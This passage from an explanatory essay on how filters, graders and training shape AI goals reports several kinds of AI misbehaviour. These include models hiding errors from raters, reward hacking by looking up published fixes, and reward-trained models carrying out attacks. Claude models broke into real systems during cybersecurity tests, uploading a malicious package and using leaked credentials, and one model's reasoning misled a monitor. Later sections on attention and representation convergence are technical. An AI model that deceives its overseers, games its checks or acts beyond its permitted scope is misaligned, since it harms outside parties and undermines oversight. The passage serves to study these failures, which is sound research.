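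### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may still have learned the unwanted behaviour but show it only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that led them to identify as Hitler. In one test, models trained without inoculation did this in 31% of answers. Inoculation suppressed the behaviour under ordinary prompts, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The persona also returned under prompts with the opposite meaning, such as an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation prompt, it returned only under very similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of a suppressed behaviour when the internal activity they produced was closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt.

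Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* attributes the problem to using one prompt with every response, which leaves the model to infer where the behaviour should stop. The paper of the same name (2026) adds clean examples under neutral, unrelated and opposite prompts to mark that boundary.

Inoculation also requires the designer to describe the behaviour accurately. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* tested it on reward hacks that looked like honest solutions. A simple request to hack made little difference to later misbehaviour. The prompt that worked was a variant of the long one used to generate the training data, and it included an example. Inoculation therefore works best when the designer already knows what the proxy is, as does deleting the opponent in Pong.

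### What the grader can see

So far, the inputs have been the model's own. Many language models also learn from people who compare their responses, and those people may see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave an early formal account of the problem. Suppose a rater sees an observation o and believes that the full course of events was s with probability B(s | o). If G(s) is the true value of those events to the rater, the rater will judge the observation to be worth

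U(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

Ordinary training assumes that raters see everything. If they don't, training favours a high average U, even where this lowers the average G.

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can hide the error message if the installation fails. Suppose success is worth 1, an openly reported failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −0.1 because it wastes the user's time. A blank log can mean either a hidden failure or a silent success. If the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the expected value of a blank log is 1 − 1.1p. The rater therefore scores a blank log above a reported failure unless p is at least about 91%. A rater who learned to expect hidden errors would raise p, but the calculation holds p fixed.

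Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its work look better than it is. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to reassure the rater that it did well. Training can correct for what raters couldn't see, but only with a good model of their beliefs. Even then, some ambiguity about what they value can remain.

Automated graders have similar blind spots. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model of that name, when rewarded for repairing software until the tests passed, sometimes found the published fix and used it to build its answer. The tests could not distinguish a repair the model had worked out from one it had looked up. The developers added training examples in which the model reconsidered its reasoning for using a published fix and returned to the task.

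Learning to exploit a grader can also affect behaviour elsewhere. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model that Anthropic trained on many tasks with exploitable rewards. The model learned to reward hack, and it misbehaved outside those tasks too. Anthropic later trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack and tested it in a simulated cyberattack scenario. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. These experiments support the worry behind the formal result, but they didn't isolate the effect of what a grader could see.

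One response is to tell the model about the grader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with how they were evaluated, so a model can learn how good behaviour under weak oversight relates to good behaviour under stronger oversight. Its two experiments are small and offer only initial evidence.

### Models that called the internet a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then thought they were closer to operational failures, because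 the models kept describing the internet as part of the simulation.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic revised its earlier view and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

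To test whether the model could recognize the evidence, the researchers showed each result it had received to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions. But the copies saw each result without the earlier context, so part of this gap may reflect the false information in the prompt. An agent that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation should discount a single clue. After ten independent clues, each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation, it should be 91% sure that its surroundings are real. Another of the models concluded that someone had built a complete replica of the internet, in which case the clues would not be independent.

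### A false belief or a bad goal

An agent may do harm because it has a false belief, even if its goals are acceptable, or because its goals give harm too little weight. Suppose an agent thinks its target is real with probability q, and it gives harm to a real target h times the weight of finishing the task. By its own standards, it should attack when qh is less than 1. If h is 100, it should stop once q passes 1%. If h is 1.05, it should stop only once q passes about 95%. If q is zero, both agents attack, so their behaviour doesn't reveal h.

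Researchers can tell them apart by changing the evidence and checking whether the actions change. Anthropic did this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with edited transcripts. When Mythos 5 was restarted just before it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the target was real, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. When one line made it unambiguously clear that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

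This pattern fits an agent that gives harm some weight, but too little. If a mistaken belief were the only cause, its effect should have shrunk as the evidence grew stronger. But a model that acknowledges its target might be real may still think this is unlikely, so the test doesn't measure q directly.

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth look different. An internal research model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of restarted runs, but it stopped in every run when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. This suggests that its belief about whether the target was real mattered more. Yet when it saw only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real targets alone and looked for simulated ones. It also abandoned the task in every run when it could quit soon after its original target had shut down. Having a way to quit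 similarly reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but mistakenly assumed it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the model's mistaken assumption about permission.

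Another possible cause is momentum, where an agent keeps doing what it has been doing. Such an agent may have neither a false belief nor a settled goal of causing harm. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Some of the restarted transcripts already contained harmful or risky steps, which may have made continuing more likely.

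Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, and it suggests that this may lead models to assume they are in one when they are unsure, though it did not find a single cause in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning runs, the model correctly recognised that a website or application was simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. Adding tasks that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate limits reduced biased reasoning, but these tasks changed the rewards as well as the inputs.

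Anthropic also found that the model's explanations could mislead a monitor. One monitoring system was more accurate when the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning, flagging about 50% of the model's actions, compared with about 1% when it could read the reasoning.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rates are encouraging, but their harmful runs can't show how much weight they would give to harm they thought was real.

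## Differences between biological and artificial filters

Findings about animals tell us about artificial agents only by analogy. The argument has three premises:

1. Brains filter their inputs.
2. The filter affects which goals an animal forms.
3. Artificial agents have filters that are similar in the relevant respects.

If all three premises are true, filters should also affect which goals artificial agents form. Nobody disputes the first. The second has reasonable support, including the icon experiment, although much of the evidence concerns habits and attention rather than goals in the stricter sense. The third is doubtful because an image format, an attention layer and a hungry mouse's thalamus have little in common physically.

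According to the simple credit rule, a filter matters because it changes how strong a feature's signal is when the reward arrives. An artificial filter that does this is similar enough to a biological one for the argument to apply, even if it is physically different. Researchers can test this directly in small agents and networks, as they did with the simulated retinas, so they don't need the analogy there. The analogy matters more for large models, where such tests are rare.

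### Why the filters exist and who sets them

Animals have to filter because nerve impulses use energy, nerves take up space and slow decisions can be fatal. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources.

Language models face a different computational burden. Ordinary attention compares each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons each time attention runs over it, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. The company DeepSeek reduced this work in a model it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small, fast component scores every earlier token, and the main attention then reads only the highest-scoring ones. *LiteTopK* (2026) gives the limit as 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token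 text. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5 models use the same method, and with long texts the scoring now takes most of the time.

This filter makes a new selection for each new token, so a word it skips once can be selected later. A cat can't recover the taste of sugar in this way. DeepSeek also added the filter to a model it had already trained, so the filter couldn't have shaped what the model learned before then.

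Evolution shapes an animal's senses and rewards together, and a species whose senses could not detect its food would probably die out. Engineers often choose an agent's input filters and rewards separately. For example, the software that shrank the maze images erased the rewarded line about half the time. Artificial filters may therefore conflict with the intended goal more often than animals' filters conflict with their needs, though nobody seems to have measured this.

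Animals also adjust their filters faster in some ways. Hunger changes a mouse's response to food cues within hours, and signals from higher brain areas can change how visual cells respond during a single look. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) contrast this with their image-captioning models, which changed the features they extracted only during training. Attention weights change with every input, and a prompt can redirect them, but the rule for computing them usually stays fixed after training.

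### How attention works in a transformer

An attention layer processes a sequence of positions, each holding a token or a patch of an image. From the contents of each position, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. (This "value" has nothing to do with expected reward.) The layer compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* to get a score sᵢⱼ, then turns the scores into weights:

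aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Position *i* then receives a weighted average of the value lists, oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so every position the layer reads contributes to the average. The layer adds this weighted average to what position *i* already held. Components called heads compute several such averages in parallel, and later layers can read all the positions again.

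Attention need not discard anything. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models give different texts different internal representations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's internal activity. A sensor or a narrow code, by contrast, can lose information permanently. So ordinary attention alone gives little reason to think that a model can't learn a given goal.

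The weighting could still influence which goal the model learns. Because vⱼ is multiplied by aᵢⱼ in the average, the correction that training sends back to vⱼ through that average is also multiplied by aᵢⱼ. In the example, the first position gets about 7.4 times the weight of the third, so the same error signal corrects it 7.4 times as strongly. Leong and colleagues' learning rule for people scales learning by attention in the same way. This is the best reason to accept the third premise for attention layers.

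Attention weights apply to positions, not to features. A yellow line's colour and shape occupy the same patches of the image, so they get the same weight. The rule that computes the value vectors can favour colour or shape, but it is the same at every position. Training corrections also travel through other heads and layers, so the model can still learn a lot about a position that gets a low weight in one head.

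### Whether the weights resemble human attention

Christian and colleagues compared the attention weights of captioning models with the eye movements of 49 people looking at the same 200 images. Some people described the scene, while others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four models on the same data, pairing two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of text generator, a transformer and the older long short-term memory network (LSTM).

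| | Match with human gaze (100% = agreement between people) | Patches attended to, out of 196 | Similarity of attention in the two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |
| LSTM models | 81–89% | about 195 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Transformer models | 47–74% | 91–148 | 0.34–0.35 |

The LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over the image. They could still match human gaze well because the comparison used only the order in which locations ranked. The transformers were more selective, but they matched human gaze less well and changed their attention between tasks more than people did. The reported transformer results also overstate the match, because they come from the best-matching of 32 heads. People have to move their eyes to find what is worth describing, whereas these models process every patch at once, so it may not be reasonable to expect a close match.

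Ignoring distractions is a better test of function. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, which is harder when the word names a different colour. In a text version, *CogBattery* (2026) found that language models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while human accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' drop was about 32 percentage points larger than the human one overall, but only about 9 points larger in models with at least 27 billion adjustable weights. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models that had to respond to one letter and ignore conflicting letters around it were right 40 to 60% of the time, compared with 93 to 96% for people.

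*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) investigated where such errors come from. Fifteen models read a series of letters and judged whether each one matched the letter a given number of places back. When they missed a match two to four places back, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right letter. Sharpening those heads' attention barely helped, but blurring the identity of the other letters throughout the network raised the models' sensitivity by a median of 0.60. On this scale, 0 is chance, and the typical score for four letters back was 0.91.

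So the models often found the right item without shutting out the others. By contrast, the mice in the light-and-sound task suppressed the distracting sense before its signals reached the cortex. Human memory may be closer to the models, since Gong's results fit theories that attribute people's errors to interference between remembered items. Gong's largest model had 14 billion weights, and the Stroop results suggest that larger models resist distraction better.

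### The case that filters matter less with scale

Even if artificial filters work as the analogy requires, their influence might fade as models grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If images and text are both partial records of one world, a powerful enough learner might reconstruct the same world from either. Changing the input would then make little difference to what the model represents.

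Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also derive convergence in an idealized world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. Certain networks that learn which observations occur close together end up with representations *f* such that

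f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c.

Here P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and *c* is a constant. Replacing every event with its picture or its description doesn't change these probabilities, so picture and text networks measure similarity in the same way. Real observations rarely correspond one to one, because a picture can have many descriptions and a description leaves out much of the picture.

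To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model represented most similarly to the image and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the caption. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that match, so two matches out of ten give 0.2. Random matching would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16.

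### Tests of convergence in 2026

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 pairs but only 0.008 with 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. For the vision model, the closest neighbours of a photographed car might be cars in the same pose, while for the language model they might be captions about the same make of car. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

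*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for larger networks' tendency to score higher by chance. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. The paper used only 1,024 pairs, so the remaining agreement may be the same broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

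Other results favour the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues had reported that the trend towards closer agreement levels off in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that it continues when the captions are detailed and accurate (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026). With such captions, vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind, though these collections were also small.

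In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether models also use their representations in similar ways. For each word, they found the direction of internal activity that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then used a sample of words to fit a rotation that lined up these directions in two models, and the same rotation lined up the directions for other words. When they took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's activity, the second model called a photographed dog an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers that had never received text, so training on paired images and text can't be the whole explanation.

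In the most relevant test for agents, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in simulated environments, varying only the visual filter, or image encoder. The predictors' representations generally became more alike during training with transformer encoders but stayed clearly different with a convolutional encoder. In one maze, the network with the convolutional encoder still planned successfully 76% of the time, slightly more often than three networks whose representations closely matched the reference model. It did much worse in some other environments, but the maze result suggests that agents can be about equally competent without developing similar representations.

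Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that such tests can disagree because they apply different standards of similarity. The paper also concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which standards independently trained models reliably meet. Scale alone therefore doesn't guarantee convergence.

### Shared representations and different goals

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, for instance. Convergence therefore doesn't refute the weakest of the three claims, however large the agent is. Huh and colleagues also exclude systems built for one narrow purpose from their hypothesis, and the maze agents would be among those systems.

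Agents that receive the same two features and represent them in the same way can still value different ones. Suppose two networks represent colour and shape identically, and both have learned that a red cross is worth 1. One assigns 0.8 to red and 0.2 to cross, while the other does the reverse. Given a red ring and a blue cross, the first chooses the ring and the second chooses the cross, even though any measure of representational similarity would give them a perfect score. Something like this happened in the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic shared most of their visual layers but learned different proxies.

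*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related problem that measures of similarity can't determine what an internal signal represents when more than one thing could account for the signal. For example, a signal that appears whenever there is a yellow line might represent yellow, lines or either.

Convergence could still make goals more alike. Under the simple credit rule, two networks with identical signals, starting values and rewards would learn identical values. Large models might then all adopt the same proxy. But this would require each signal to have the same strength in every model, and ranking each object's neighbours in the same order isn't enough to ensure that. Suppose colour has a strength of 1 in two networks, while shape has a strength of 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. In both, a red cross is closer to a red ring than to a blue cross, and every other object's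 neighbours also come in the same order. Yet after training on red crosses, colour would get 80% of the value in the first network and 55% in the second.

Murphy and Brostow's result is harder to dismiss because it concerns what representations do, not just how they are arranged. But they tested which words a model produces or which objects it recognizes, not which objects it would pursue. A direct test would give agents with different image encoders the same rewards for reaching red crosses, then have them choose between red rings and blue crosses. If larger agents with different encoders agreed more often than smaller ones, scale would be reducing the filter's influence on goals.

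Language models already give a reason for doubt. Tan and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 that started with identical representations. The copies were trained on the same answers, but adding one sentence to the prompts changed which habit they kept.
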